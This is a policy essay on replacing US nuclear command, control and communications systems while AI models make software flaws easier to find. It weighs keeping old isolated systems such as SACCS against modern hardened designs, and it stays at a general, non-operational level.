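# Digitizing Nuclear Command and Control in an Age of AI Vulnerability Discovery

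## Nuclear command systems and the replacement now under way

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn a government of nuclear attack, support its leaders while they decide what to do, and carry their orders to the forces that hold the weapons. Every nuclear-armed state has some version of it. Outsiders know most about the American version, but even there the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives only an estimate of its size, about 250 separate ground, air and space systems spread across the armed services and commands.

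The United States is replacing many nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems designed in the 1970s and 1980s. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that sustaining and modernizing NC3 would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. The new equipment runs on modern software, connects to more networks and uses more commercial technology. AI models can now find software flaws quickly and cheaply, including in decades-old code. Some specialists would keep the old isolated equipment, while others would replace it and harden the replacement. A third group would combine different kinds of systems so that no single flaw disables them all. A fourth doubts that any design can be secure enough and would prefer a nuclear policy that doesn't depend on any of them.

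That dispute rests on a requirement that specialists call the always/never rule. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never work without that order. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, calls the first half positive control and the second negative control. Measures that strengthen one can weaken the other. A lock that stops an unauthorized launch can also jam and stop an authorized one, and a spare radio channel that protects an order from interference is one more channel on which somebody could try to send a forgery. An intruder in the computers could attack positive control by blocking a real order, or negative control by inserting a false one. The rule does not cover a third danger, which is that false warning data could lead a president to give a genuine order that every lock in the system would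 let through.

### How a launch order travels

If Russia launched missiles at the United States, the first sign would come from the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), a group of satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines. Some minutes later, ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain would begin to track the missiles in flight. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system would combine these reports. It relies on what the Congressional Research Service calls dual phenomenology, the use of two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that one faulty instrument cannot raise the alarm alone.

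According to Hays, an intercontinental attack may allow only 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and missiles from a nearby submarine a few minutes. Officers use that time to hold a series of scripted conferences over secure lines. These connect the president and the secretary of defense with the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and with Strategic Command, the Nebraska headquarters that runs the nuclear forces. A military aide stays near the president with the "football", a briefcase that holds the war plans and communications equipment. To give an order, the president chooses an option and proves his identity with codes printed on a card called the "biscuit".

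The command center then turns the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and sends it over several channels at once.

- **The missile crew** sits in an underground launch center. It can receive the message over a ground network called the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, by radio, or by satellite. The crew checks the message and then needs two people acting together to launch. If an attack has destroyed the launch centers, officers aboard a Navy aircraft, the E-6B Mercury, can send launch commands to the missiles themselves.
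- **The submarine** stays submerged, since surfacing would give away its position. Very low frequency radio passes through seawater, so the order comes from transmitters on shore or from an E-6B trailing a long wire antenna behind it. Satellite channels carry far more data, but they require the submarine to raise an antenna.
- **The bomber** may be waiting beside a runway or already in the air. Its crew receives the order by high-frequency or ultra-high-frequency radio or through a satellite terminal. Bombers are the one part of the force that a president can call back after launch.

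All three crews confirm the message against sealed codes they received beforehand, and no one person has enough information or access to complete the procedure. Most weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that open only with the right code. The government publishes no details of modern links.

Much of this depends on buildings, cables and antennas that a nuclear attack would destroy in its first minutes. American planners therefore distinguish the everyday network, which is broad and fast, from a small core, which they call the thin line, intended to work during and after a nuclear war. The thin line is meant to keep the president continuously connected to the forces and has little capacity for anything else. The government does not publish a full list of its components, but public descriptions of survivable command repeatedly include the same few: the E-6B aircraft;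 the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 from which the president could command; the hardened Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites; the terminals that communicate with them; and the low-frequency radio link to submarines. Almost all of these are now due for replacement.

### What the United States is replacing

*The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), pairs most of the old systems with their successors. The table combines that list with the command-aircraft and terminal programs that the Congressional Research Service describes.

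| Task | In service or retiring | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile | Minuteman III | Sentinel |
| Missile submarine | 14 Ohio-class | 12 Columbia-class |
| Stealth bomber | B-2 | B-21 |
| Air-launched cruise missile | ALCM | Long Range Standoff weapon |
| Flying command center for the president | E-4B | E-4C |
| Radio relay to submarines | E-6B | E-130J |
| Flying backup command post and missile launch control | E-6B | "Looking Glass-Next", still undefined |
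| Missile-warning satellites | SBIRS | Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared |
| Hardened communications satellites | AEHF | Evolved Strategic SATCOM |
| Satellite terminals at command posts | Milstar-era terminals | Family of Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals |

The older B-52 bomber stays in service, with new engines and a new radar.

Progress is uneven, and Sentinel is in the most trouble. Its costs rose past the threshold that triggers a review under the Nunn-McCurdy law, and the Pentagon then withdrew the program's approval to enter full development, according to *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The trade newsletter ExchangeMonitor (2026) reported in February that the Air Force expected to fly a Sentinel from a test pad in 2027, but not from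 a silo until March 2028. GAO found a delay of about four years from the original plan. A July article, ExchangeMonitor's *GAO* (2026), described steadier progress on the new cruise missile and the B-52 upgrades, although software integration remained a concern for the bomber's radar.

The command aircraft matter more to NC3 than the missiles do, and their future is less settled. The Air Force awarded the E-4C contract to Sierra Nevada Corporation in 2024, and Cortino and Murphy do not expect the aircraft in operation before the middle or late 2030s. The Navy's E-130J will take over only one of the E-6B's two jobs, relaying communications to submarines. The E-6B also serves as a flying command post and launch control center, and the furthest step the Air Force had taken toward replacing it in that job was to announce an industry day in December 2025. Congress was concerned enough to withhold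 some Air Force money until it received an acquisition strategy. Meanwhile, the Navy is extending the E-6B's life to 2038. Terminals are further along. The head of Strategic Command told Congress in 2024 that the command-post models were almost fully fielded.

Delivery dates in this field are unreliable. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programs, nuclear and conventional, found that major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. Several had postponed important intermediate steps without moving their final delivery dates, which led the auditors to question how realistic those dates were. The delays help NC3 security in one way, because engineers can still change designs that are not yet final. They also mean that old and new equipment will have to work side by side for longer than planned.

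### How much of it is digital

The best-known figure is that 41 of 46 programs in or related to the modernization were adding new or upgraded digital components. It comes from *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization* (Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2020), a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks. Dumbacher and Stoutland searched the budget requests for fiscal years 2020 and 2021 for plans to add digital or automated parts, and interviewed 17 specialists on an unclassified basis. They also found that 11 of the 46 programs were adding automation or machine learning. The 41 programs adding digital components included all eight from the Navy, all six from the Space Force, and 23 of 25 from the Air Force. The Department of Energy, which makes the warheads, had the lowest share, at four of seven.

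The count shows that nearly the whole modernization involves digitization, but it is much weaker evidence of how exposed the resulting systems will be. It records only yes or no, so it gives a new cockpit display the same weight as a networked planning system, and it leaves out which systems connect to which. Dumbacher and Stoutland note that many command-and-control upgrades do not appear as separate programs in the budget data, so the sample covers NC3 itself least well. The count is also six years old and predates the E-4C contract and the decision to split the E-6B's work. No comparable public count has replaced it.

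Only a few of the changes in these 41 programs replace analog equipment with computers. The B61-12 bomb, for example, has the first digital interface in its family, though some of the aircraft that carry it will keep using an analog connection. Computers have been part of nuclear warning since the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defense system linked its control centers through one of the first computer networks. In 1979 a training tape fed false signs of a Soviet attack into the warning system, and in 1980 a failed computer chip did much the same. Both incidents put American forces on higher alert, and neither was caused by a cyberattack. The ground network that carries launch orders ran on a 1970s IBM computer with floppy disks until 2019. These older machines were already digital, and they differed from their successors in having few connections to other systems.

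### Flaws, and ways to reach them

A system's **attack surface** is the set of points where an attacker could insert data or code, extract them, or alter the system. An **air gap** is the absence of any connection between a system and outside networks. An old computer behind an air gap has a small attack surface, but an attacker could still tamper with the spare parts and updates that technicians bring in.

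A **vulnerability** is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. For example, when the Pentagon tested the B61-12's new tail kit, it found a cybersecurity vulnerability in one component and judged that a repair would take little time or money. An **exploit** is a working method of using a vulnerability to produce an effect the attacker wants. A **zero-day** is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could repair it, named for the zero days they have had to prepare.

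Finding vulnerabilities used to take scarce experts a great deal of time. **AI vulnerability discovery** is the use of AI models to find them instead and, often, to write the exploits too. The models already have a strong record on ordinary software, but that doesn't establish how well they would do on old military code that few outsiders have seen. An isolated system can have many flaws but hardly any that attackers can reach. The modernization is adding network connections, which increase the number of flaws attackers can reach, while better AI is increasing the number they know about.

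The boundary of NC3's attack surface is also hard to define. Shanahan (2025), a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that even full descriptions of the enterprise omit many ordinary military networks and sensors that feed into it. Nearly half the programs in the 2020 sample serve conventional forces as well as nuclear ones, and Hays notes that the AEHF satellites, certified for nuclear orders, spend most of their time on conventional traffic. Sharing systems with conventional forces increases the number of terminals and the number of people with access.

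### The launch order again, with the new equipment

In the older attack-warning system, a small number of certified sensors report through closely managed links. The ground system for the new warning satellites has an open architecture and can take in data from other sensors. An executive at its contractor, Raytheon, compared it to a smartphone for which universities and small companies could write applications. Each added source or application is a new point of entry for an attacker. The extra sensors may also make the warning system harder to disable, because an attacker would have to blind more of them.

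To order a nuclear strike, the president still reads codes from a card, according to public descriptions, and the card contains no software to break into. But Strategic Command prepares the president's options on a planning network that was due for extensive software upgrades when Dumbacher and Stoutland wrote, and they found few public details about it. An intruder in that network could influence the president's decision by altering the options, without having to forge an order.

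The replacement adds entry points most clearly at the step where the order is sent. Cortino and Murphy describe a shift toward internet-like networks and digital services, which may not all be proven for wartime conditions. The Pentagon is also building a network to connect the sensors and forces of all the military services, and General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that NC3 would operate in parts of it. But many satellite systems are getting stronger encryption, which closes off ways of reading or imitating their traffic that older equipment might have left open.

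The main addition for missile crews is planned to be temporary. Command links must serve both Minuteman and Sentinel while Sentinel replaces Minuteman, and some legacy systems will need new connections to weapons that may outlast them. Bombers would get permanent additions. Upgrade plans in the 2020 sample included data links through which a crew could receive new targets in flight, creating an entry point that an aircraft with fixed targets does not have.

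The submarine is the clearest case of a shift in where an attacker could get in. Very low frequency radio will still carry the order through the water, and that narrow channel gives an intruder little room. On board, however, the Columbia class will share software with Virginia-class attack submarines, for which the Navy has planned a classified local network and a fiber-optic backbone. Public documents do not make clear which of those features the Columbia class will get. To the extent that it gets any of them, the concern shifts from the antenna to the shipyard and the software supplier.

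Hays sees a growing cyber risk where older and newer components connect, since malicious code or false signals could cross from one to the other. If that is right, the system may be most exposed during the changeover. That will last well into the next decade, as the E-6B is due to fly until 2038 and Sentinel has yet to launch from a silo.

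## The case for keeping old and isolated systems

One way to avoid the dangers of a changeover is to leave the old equipment in place. Hayat Alvi, a professor at the U.S. Naval War College who was speaking for herself, said in The Record's 2022 article *Are America's nuclear systems so old they're un-hackable?*, "If it's not broken, it doesn't need to be fixed." She argued that the equipment has worked for decades and that replacing it with modern technology invites new risks and sabotage.

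Herbert Lin, a Stanford professor who wrote a book on cyber threats to nuclear weapons, said in the same article that people always want computers to do more, which requires making them more complex. He said "complexity is the enemy of security", because each added part may have a weakness that nobody has considered. Lin's conclusion was milder than Alvi's. He thought officials should be careful about how they modernize, but he didn't argue against modernizing.

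Neither of them was talking about AI, but AI vulnerability discovery arguably strengthens their case. If flaws are becoming easy to find everywhere, the most valuable defenses are those that still work when the code has many flaws, such as the absence of a network connection. On this reasoning, each new connection weakens security more now than it did in 2022.

### The network with no internet address

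The standard example is the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), the ground network that carries launch orders from Strategic Command to missile and bomber crews. The Air Force first fielded it in 1963, according to the trade site Airforce Technology, which counted 93 active nodes across the country. Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye* summarizes GAO's 2016 review of the system. SACCS ran on a 1970s IBM Series/1 computer with eight-inch floppy disks, and its programs were in assembly language, which corresponds closely to the processor's own instructions. The system had 175 users and cost $5.6 million a year to run.

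The disks lasted longer than the Air Force intended. ExchangeMonitor's *Secure Communications System for U.S. Nuclear Forces to Receive Upgrade* (2014) reported that the Air Force had signed a $10.4 million contract that year for new storage, due by May 2016, but the disks stayed in use until June 2019. For *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*, Insinna (2019) interviewed Lt. Col. Jason Rossi, who commanded the squadron that maintains SACCS. "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address," Rossi said, referring to the number that identifies a machine on an internet-style network. He also said of SACCS that "it's the age that provides that security."

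Parts of the system were newer, however. Air Force programmers were constantly rewriting its code, mostly the software and screens that missile crews use, and Rossi acknowledged recent enhancements for speed or connectivity. Any flaw in that code would be new, however old the computer running it. Insinna could not establish whether the Air Force had carried out the terminal and processor upgrades it had planned for 2017.

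The Air Force was already trying to replace SACCS when Rossi praised it. The U.S. Air Force's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications* (2015), a budget document, scheduled the work to finish in fiscal year 2020. The U.S. Air Force's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications* (2019) scheduled full operation for late fiscal year 2023 and described a plan to replace every network component with a message system that the Navy had developed. HigherGov's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications*, a commercial summary of the fiscal year 2025 budget request, still lists risk-reduction work, a phase that the 2019 schedule had ending in 2019. The fiscal year 2026 request, summarized in HigherGov's *Strategic Command And Control*, included money for procurement and spare parts for a group of systems that includes SACCS.

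The replacement will remove the protection that Rossi described. SACCS now uses time-division multiplexing, which gives each channel a fixed turn on a shared line. Its successor will use the Internet Protocol, so its machines will have IP addresses. The Air Force can run such a network without any link to the public internet, but attackers know far more about Internet Protocol equipment than about 1970s message switches. The Air Force evidently did not think the old system was safe enough. Eight months before Rossi's interview, it told Congress that the new equipment would mitigate unspecified "cybersecurity issues".

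SACCS is also a poor guide to the safety of the thin line's aircraft, satellites and radio links. The Air Force classes it as "non-survivable", meaning planners do not count on it after a nuclear attack, and most of those thin-line systems cannot depend on buried cables.

### What the generals said

General C. Robert Kehler, then head of Strategic Command, was the most senior officer to defend old equipment in public. At a hearing in March 2013, Senator Carl Levin read him a finding by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, that most nuclear systems had never been assessed against a sophisticated cyberattack. Kehler replied that much of nuclear command and control was a legacy system, which helped "in some ways" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense Authorization for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2014*, 2013). He said the connections were "in some cases"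 hard-wired from point to point, which made it very difficult for a cyber threat to arise from outside.

Kehler's claim was narrow, and he qualified it heavily. He was "very concerned" about a cyberattack on nuclear command and on the weapons themselves. He was confident that the pieces his command had examined had no significant vulnerability, but a comprehensive end-to-end review was still "homework", and he said that "we don't know what we don't know." His command had recently finished reviewing the Minuteman missile system. He called aircraft in flight and submarines under way "a little bit of different problem", though he was confident in the links to them. Later accounts have made his claim sound broader. The Arms Control Association reported that he said "many" of the systems were hard-wired, but he had said "in some cases".

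A year later Major General Jack Weinstein, who commanded the missile force, told CBS News' *Inside America's missile fields* that cyber engineers had analyzed the launch centers' old computers a few years before. He said they had found the systems "extremely secure" from hackers, partly because they were so old and had no internet connection. The analysis is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what the engineers tested or whether they considered an attacker who had access to spare parts or updates.

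Alvi's point that the equipment has worked for decades is weaker evidence than it sounds. Kehler (2017), in *Statement of Gen C. Robert Kehler, USAF (ret)*, recalled that before he retired in late 2013 the command "had also begun" to evaluate its networks for cyber intrusions. If that checking was as recent as his wording suggests, the long record without a known intrusion mostly covers years when few people were looking for one. The record also includes no real launch order, only routine traffic and exercises.

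### Isolation, obscurity and simplicity

The argument that old systems are safe because they are old combines three separate claims. The first is isolation, which means that an attacker has no path to the system. The second is obscurity, which means that outsiders do not know how the system works. Relying on their ignorance for protection is called **security through obscurity**. The third is simplicity, which means that the system does so little that it has few places where flaws can occur. Kehler was talking about isolation. Lin was talking about simplicity when he warned against complexity, and about obscurity when he said that very few people know "how to get at" the oldest systems. Rossi and Weinstein credited age itself, but an old system is not necessarily isolated, obscure or simple.

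A system can be isolated without being obscure or simple. A new submarine on patrol is hard for hackers to reach, but it may carry a lot of modern software that engineers at several companies know well. Its protection from hacking then depends on isolation alone. The builders of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz also relied on an air gap, but the Stuxnet worm crossed it and wrecked centrifuges.

Old mainframe computers can be obscure without being isolated, since many sit on busy networks and run large programs. At the 2013 hearing, Senator James Inhofe described them as relics of the 1980s and 1990s that were still integral to the country's core infrastructure. General Keith Alexander, then head of Cyber Command, agreed that they needed more protection and said they were among the things "we don't normally look at". Attackers may have neglected these machines because they are unfamiliar,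 but defenders have neglected them too.

The very low frequency radio link to submarines is simple, but it is not isolated or especially obscure. Anyone with a suitable antenna can receive its signals, and textbooks explain the physics. The narrow channel and the crew's check of each message protect the link.

SACCS has a mixed record on these three claims. It is isolated from the internet, but it is a national network with 93 nodes, and people and equipment come into contact with it at each one. It is also less obscure than its reputation suggests. IBM sold the Series/1 commercially, and The Record reports that spare parts often came from eBay, where a foreign intelligence service could also buy them. An openly published U.S. Air Force instruction describes the network's two main subsystems and identifies the squadron that supports its software, though the code itself is still not public.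 SACCS is probably simple by modern standards, since a 1970s minicomputer can hold only a limited amount of code, but there is no public figure for the length of its code, so outsiders cannot check.

Of the three protections, obscurity is the most at risk from AI, because AI models could speed up **reverse engineering** (working out how a program or device functions without its design documents), which has always been slow expert work. Once an attacker has a copy of the code and understands it, the defender cannot make it obscure again. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have followed the rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A nuclear network that fails this test depends on nobody ever stealing a copy of its code. Isolation holds up better, because finding a flaw with AI does not necessarily give an attacker a way to reach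 it. Simplicity still helps, because a small program gives an attacker's model fewer flaws to find and is easier for a defender's model to check.

### Giving up capability on purpose

If simplicity, not age, protects a system, engineers could build a new one that is just as simple. Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, made the general case for doing so in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014), which compared digital technology to food that both nourishes and poisons. He argued that the country could not give up the technology, but that the government should deliberately sacrifice some of the benefits of computing in a few vital systems, those whose failure might leave leaders unable to make or carry out a decision fundamental to national security. He recommended stripping these systems down so that they do less and have fewer vulnerabilities, keeping people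 and non-digital steps in the process, and adding backups of different kinds.

Nuclear command suits this approach unusually well, because an Emergency Action Message is short and the essential job is to deliver and authenticate it. According to the Air Force, SACCS also carries force status reports and general information messages. A Danzig-style replacement might carry only launch orders, with the rest moving to a separate network. Commanders would lose some convenience, but the system would need less code for handling incoming messages, which attackers would try to exploit.

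But some of the capability that designers might give up also protects against accidents. John Lauder, a former director of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, told The Record that new technology could do much to prevent mistakes like the 2018 false missile alert in Hawaii. That alert came from a state agency, but the nuclear command system has had false warnings too. A warning system with more sensors and better displays might catch an error that a simpler one would pass along, so Danzig's approach is easier to defend for the channel that carries the order than for the system that warns of attack.

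Danzig has since turned to AI, and his emphasis has shifted from doing less to moving faster. Danzig (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security*, warned that national security officials urgently need to prepare better for AI's effect on cybersecurity. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded that July, he said that AI automates both attacks on software and its defense. He left open which side will gain in the long run and focused on a first-mover advantage that is "significant but perishable". A country that gets these capabilities first can repair its own systems before others attack them, or plant exploits in an opponent's. He thought the Pentagon already knew about AI but had not yet acted on that knowledge.

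The two arguments are compatible, since a small system is quicker to search and repair than a large one. But the second is hard to reconcile with Alvi's advice to leave working equipment alone. If the owners of an old system never examine it, they give up the head start that Danzig describes. Taking both arguments seriously would mean keeping the old equipment and its isolation while having the Air Force search the code with the best models available. The programmers Rossi commanded in 2019 were already rewriting that code, so they could have acted on the results.

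### What would make this view right

The case for keeping old systems depends on three conditions. First, their isolation must exist in practice and last through every repair, software update and new connection, since one contaminated part could be enough to compromise a system. Second, the systems must stay secure against an attacker who already has the manuals and a copy of the code, because AI makes it unwise to rely on obscurity. Third, there must be evidence that the old programs have fewer usable flaws than their replacements would, not just fewer known ones. No such comparison is public for NC3.

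Keeping SACCS also requires equipment that works, and the Air Force told Congress in 2015 and again in 2019 that some of it was past repair. Sentinel creates a second difficulty because it will replace the missile force's command-and-control infrastructure along with the missile. The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* gives the early 2030s as the target for Sentinel's first operational use. To keep SACCS after that, the Air Force would have to keep Minuteman as well or connect the old network to the new missile. Connecting them would create the kind of junction between old and new systems that Hays considers a growing cyber risk.

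## The case for replacing them with modern, hardened systems

The first reason nuclear commanders give in pressing for new equipment is that the old equipment is wearing out. General Stephen Davis, who leads the Air Force command that operates the missiles and bombers, told senators there was "no remaining margin in our legacy forces" (Davis, 2026, *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*). He counted 410 aging-related risks to the availability of the Minuteman III missile and said suppliers of its parts were disappearing. Mechanics were stripping parts from some B-52 bombers to keep others flying, at more than twice the rate the Air Force considers acceptable. That work took 13,800 hours in fiscal year 2025.

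But Davis also reported that 98 percent of the Minuteman force was mission capable, and he cited a Pentagon study that concluded the missile could remain a viable deterrent with targeted improvements. So far, aging has mostly meant more work for maintainers and longer waits for parts. Modernizers worry that this can go on for years and then end abruptly when a part fails and nobody can supply another. In 2015, the U.S. Air Force warned Congress that it might be unable to operate its floppy-disk messaging system once the spares ran out.

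GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016) describes the same decline across government computing. Manufacturers stop making parts, and software companies stop issuing patches, leaving known flaws open. All 12 agencies GAO examined reported using unsupported operating systems or components. The Defense Department was one of five still using 1980s and 1990s Microsoft operating systems that had lost support more than a decade earlier, although GAO did not say that any of these were in nuclear systems.

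People who can maintain old systems also become scarce. Programs in assembly language typically run only on the make of computer they were written for, and agencies may have to pay extra for staff who can maintain them. GAO reported that the Social Security Administration rehired retirees to look after its old code, but there is no public count of the people who still understand the old nuclear systems. Andrew Futter, a British specialist on cyber threats to nuclear weapons, thinks modernization could make the loss of understanding worse. He told VICE News' *The Plan to Make America's Nukes Great Again Could Go Horribly Wrong* that commanders may end up with systems they don't understand, and may then find it harder to catch a computer's false report. New equipment solves the problem of retiring experts only if the military trains and keeps new experts.

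Aging matters most where there are few spares. In *The Three-Body Problem*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, former undersecretary of defense for policy Eric Edelman (2026) calls age perhaps the biggest source of strain on NC3. He argues that decades of cost-cutting have left so few command aircraft that a bird strike or a ground collision can noticeably weaken the system. Two of these aircraft, both E-6Bs, had serious accidents in 2019 alone.

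### The 2010 missile outage

Advocates of modernization often cite an incident on October 23, 2010, when launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the force at the time. Five underground launch centers share responsibility for those missiles and take turns sending queries to check their condition. One center began transmitting in the wrong time slot, according to an official Pentagon account, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine it was like 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. The crews needed about 45 minutes to isolate the fault, and they switched control of all 50 missiles to a single center.

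The official investigation traced the fault to a replacement circuit card that was an eighth of an inch short of fully seated in its slot, according to *Missteps plague U.S. nuclear missile force* (Burns, 2013). A similar fault had occurred in 1998, and the Air Force had never adopted some of the resulting recommendations. One recommended precaution was to lay a straightedge across the cards after replacing any of them. The investigators wrote that this might have completely prevented the 2010 outage.

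Accounts differ on whether the crews could still have launched the missiles. The Air Force said it never lost the ability to launch them (Associated Press, 2010), and officials said an airborne launch control center could have taken over. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a Princeton researcher, wrote in *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017; a New York Times op-ed reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat) that the crews could not have fired on a president's order or told whether an enemy was trying to launch. Both accounts could be partly right, since Blair was writing about the crews underground and the Air Force was also counting the aircraft. But the Air Force spokesman said the crews, too, had several command and control systems available throughout, and the public record does not settle the dispute.

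John Noonan, who had served on missile crews at the base, called the outage "a very serious reliability issue" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ex-Missileer Wyoming Incident Highlights Reliability Concerns*. But the outage is weak evidence of wear, because the loose card was a new replacement that a maintenance worker had installed about ten hours earlier, according to Air Force records reviewed by VICE News. Somebody could seat a card badly in a brand-new computer too. The outage is better evidence of two other weaknesses. The design let one center transmitting out of turn drown out the rest, and for most of an hour the crews could not tell a loose card from an attack. "I… we… have no idea what's happening right now," a lieutenant told a support center by telephone. Guards spent several hours checking the missiles at all 50 sites.

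### How hardening limits an attack

The second argument for replacement is that designers of the older systems relied on guards, buried cables and secret codes to keep intruders out, and gave operators few ways to detect or contain one who got in. In *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (2019), John Harvey, a former senior Pentagon official for nuclear defense programs, recommends that operators assume "the bad guys are already inside" and learn to work around them. He regards cybersecurity as a job that lasts for the life of a system, and criticizes officials who want to know what to buy so that they can be done with it.

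Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A spy who taps a cable or records a radio signal learns that a message was sent, and perhaps its length, but not its contents. Encryption doesn't protect the computers at either end, which have to hold the message in readable form.

Authentication lets a receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. The sender's computer combines the message with a secret key to produce a short tag, and the receiver rejects any message whose tag doesn't match. If the message also carries a serial number or the time, an attacker can't record a real order and play it back later. With a digital signature, the receiver's key can check tags but can't create them, so an enemy who captured the receiver's terminal couldn't use it to forge orders. Launch crews already authenticate orders with sealed codes. A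 modern network can also authenticate warning data, status reports and software updates, which an intruder might prefer to falsify instead of orders. Authentication can't help if the intruder controls the sender's computer, because the false message will then carry a genuine tag.

Some authentication requires no new technology. Blair's op-ed describes a flaw, found by the Pentagon in the mid-1990s, that could have let outside hackers take control of the Navy radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy then required crews to confirm any unexpected launch order through a second source before accepting it. Blair learned of this from interviews with military officials. If his account is right, an older system was more vulnerable to hacking than its age suggested, and the Navy removed much of the risk with a new rule.

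Separation of functions means putting different jobs on different machines, with as few links between them as possible. An intruder who gets into a maintenance computer then has to break through again to reach the planning system, and again to reach the equipment that sends orders. Suppose an attack takes four such steps and defenders have a 30 percent chance of noticing each one. The attacker's chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. This assumes the steps are independent. If the machines all run the same flawed software, one exploit may work on all of them.

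Those odds depend on monitoring, or recording what the machines do and looking for anything unusual. Monitoring can reveal an attack that uses a zero-day because a defender can notice a computer behaving strangely without knowing the flaw. It suits nuclear networks fairly well, since their routine traffic ought to be regular. It is hard to add to very old computers because they have little room for records. One of the messaging system's floppy disks held 80 kilobytes. Monitoring software also needs broad access to the machines it monitors, which makes it a tempting target.

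A zero-trust system checks every request, even those from inside the network, to verify the user's identity, the device's condition and the user's permission to take that particular action. A stolen password or an infected laptop therefore gives an attacker much less access. But ordinary zero-trust networks often rely on central servers for these checks, and an attack that destroyed the servers could lock out legitimate users. That would still block unauthorized use, as the "never" half of the always/never rule requires, but it would violate the "always" half by blocking authorized use too. Equipment on the thin line would have to make its checks locally, with keys it already held.

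AI vulnerability discovery makes these methods more valuable, because all of them are meant to limit what an attacker can do with a flaw the defender missed. But the methods are themselves largely software, which will have its own flaws. Designers can reduce the number of flaws by using memory-safe programming languages and can plan for faster repairs than a 1970s computer allows.

Harvey would also establish a permanent "red team" of attackers to test the defenses. He thinks the work needs people trained almost to doctoral level who spend much of their careers on it, and he doubts that young officers on two-year assignments are enough. New equipment would not fix this staffing problem or the secrecy that often bars experts in attack from sharing what they know with experts in defense.

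### New threats and longer conversations

Even a perfectly maintained old system might not suit the wars that planners now expect. General Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that NC3 was "my biggest concern" and called it "robust, resilient, and ancient", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear C3 Upgrade Tops Modernization Priority List*. In his prepared statement, he warned that any delay in modernizing it could reduce the president's ability to respond to a strategic threat.

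Edelman's main fear is decapitation, an attack that kills the president and the designated successors and damages NC3 badly enough to prevent retaliation. In 2021 China tested what appears to have been a system that carries a hypersonic glider part of the way around the Earth in orbit before releasing it. The glider can approach from an unusual direction and maneuver on its way down, so warning crews may have trouble telling where it is going. Russia and China have both tested missiles that can destroy satellites, and Russia may be developing a satellite that would carry a nuclear weapon. The United States also has to deter both countries at once. Edelman notes that after retaliating against one, planners may need to hold back some forces to deter the other. The command system would then have to keep working long after the first exchange.

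Harvey starts from the president's need for information. He says the Cold War system prepared the president for a "multiple choice test", picking an attack option within minutes, which required little bandwidth. A war today might begin with hacking, attacks on satellites and conventional strikes, followed by one or two nuclear explosions. The president would then face an "essay test". He would want to know how the conventional fighting was going, whether missile defenses had worked, what the attacker was saying and how anyone knew the information was accurate. He might want to talk to allies or the enemy. Harvey thinks this calls for secure voice, video and data links, comparable to a fast internet connection, that would work during a nuclear war wherever the president was.

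This is a good argument for better conferencing and warning, but a weaker one for changing the channel that carries the launch order, since that order is as short as ever. Many of Edelman's recommendations are physical or organizational, such as rehearsing the succession plans and fully funding the command aircraft, and defenders of the old equipment could support most of them. He concedes that some older technology is much less vulnerable to network attack than newer systems.

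Harvey himself says that the pressure for speed has also eased in some respects. Each American land-based missile now carries one warhead instead of several, which makes it a less attractive target, and a growing share of warheads is on submarines that a surprise attack is unlikely to destroy. A president can therefore wait out an attack more safely than during the Cold War. Harvey's essay test is mostly an argument for using that time well.

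### Decades without a known intrusion

Kehler's account suggests that few people were looking for intruders during most of the decades in which nobody found one, which makes the lack of reports weaker evidence that nobody got in. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance of an intrusion at 50 percent. The lack of any report should lower that estimate to about 9 percent if the defenders would detect 90 percent of intrusions, but only to about 47 percent if they would detect 10 percent.

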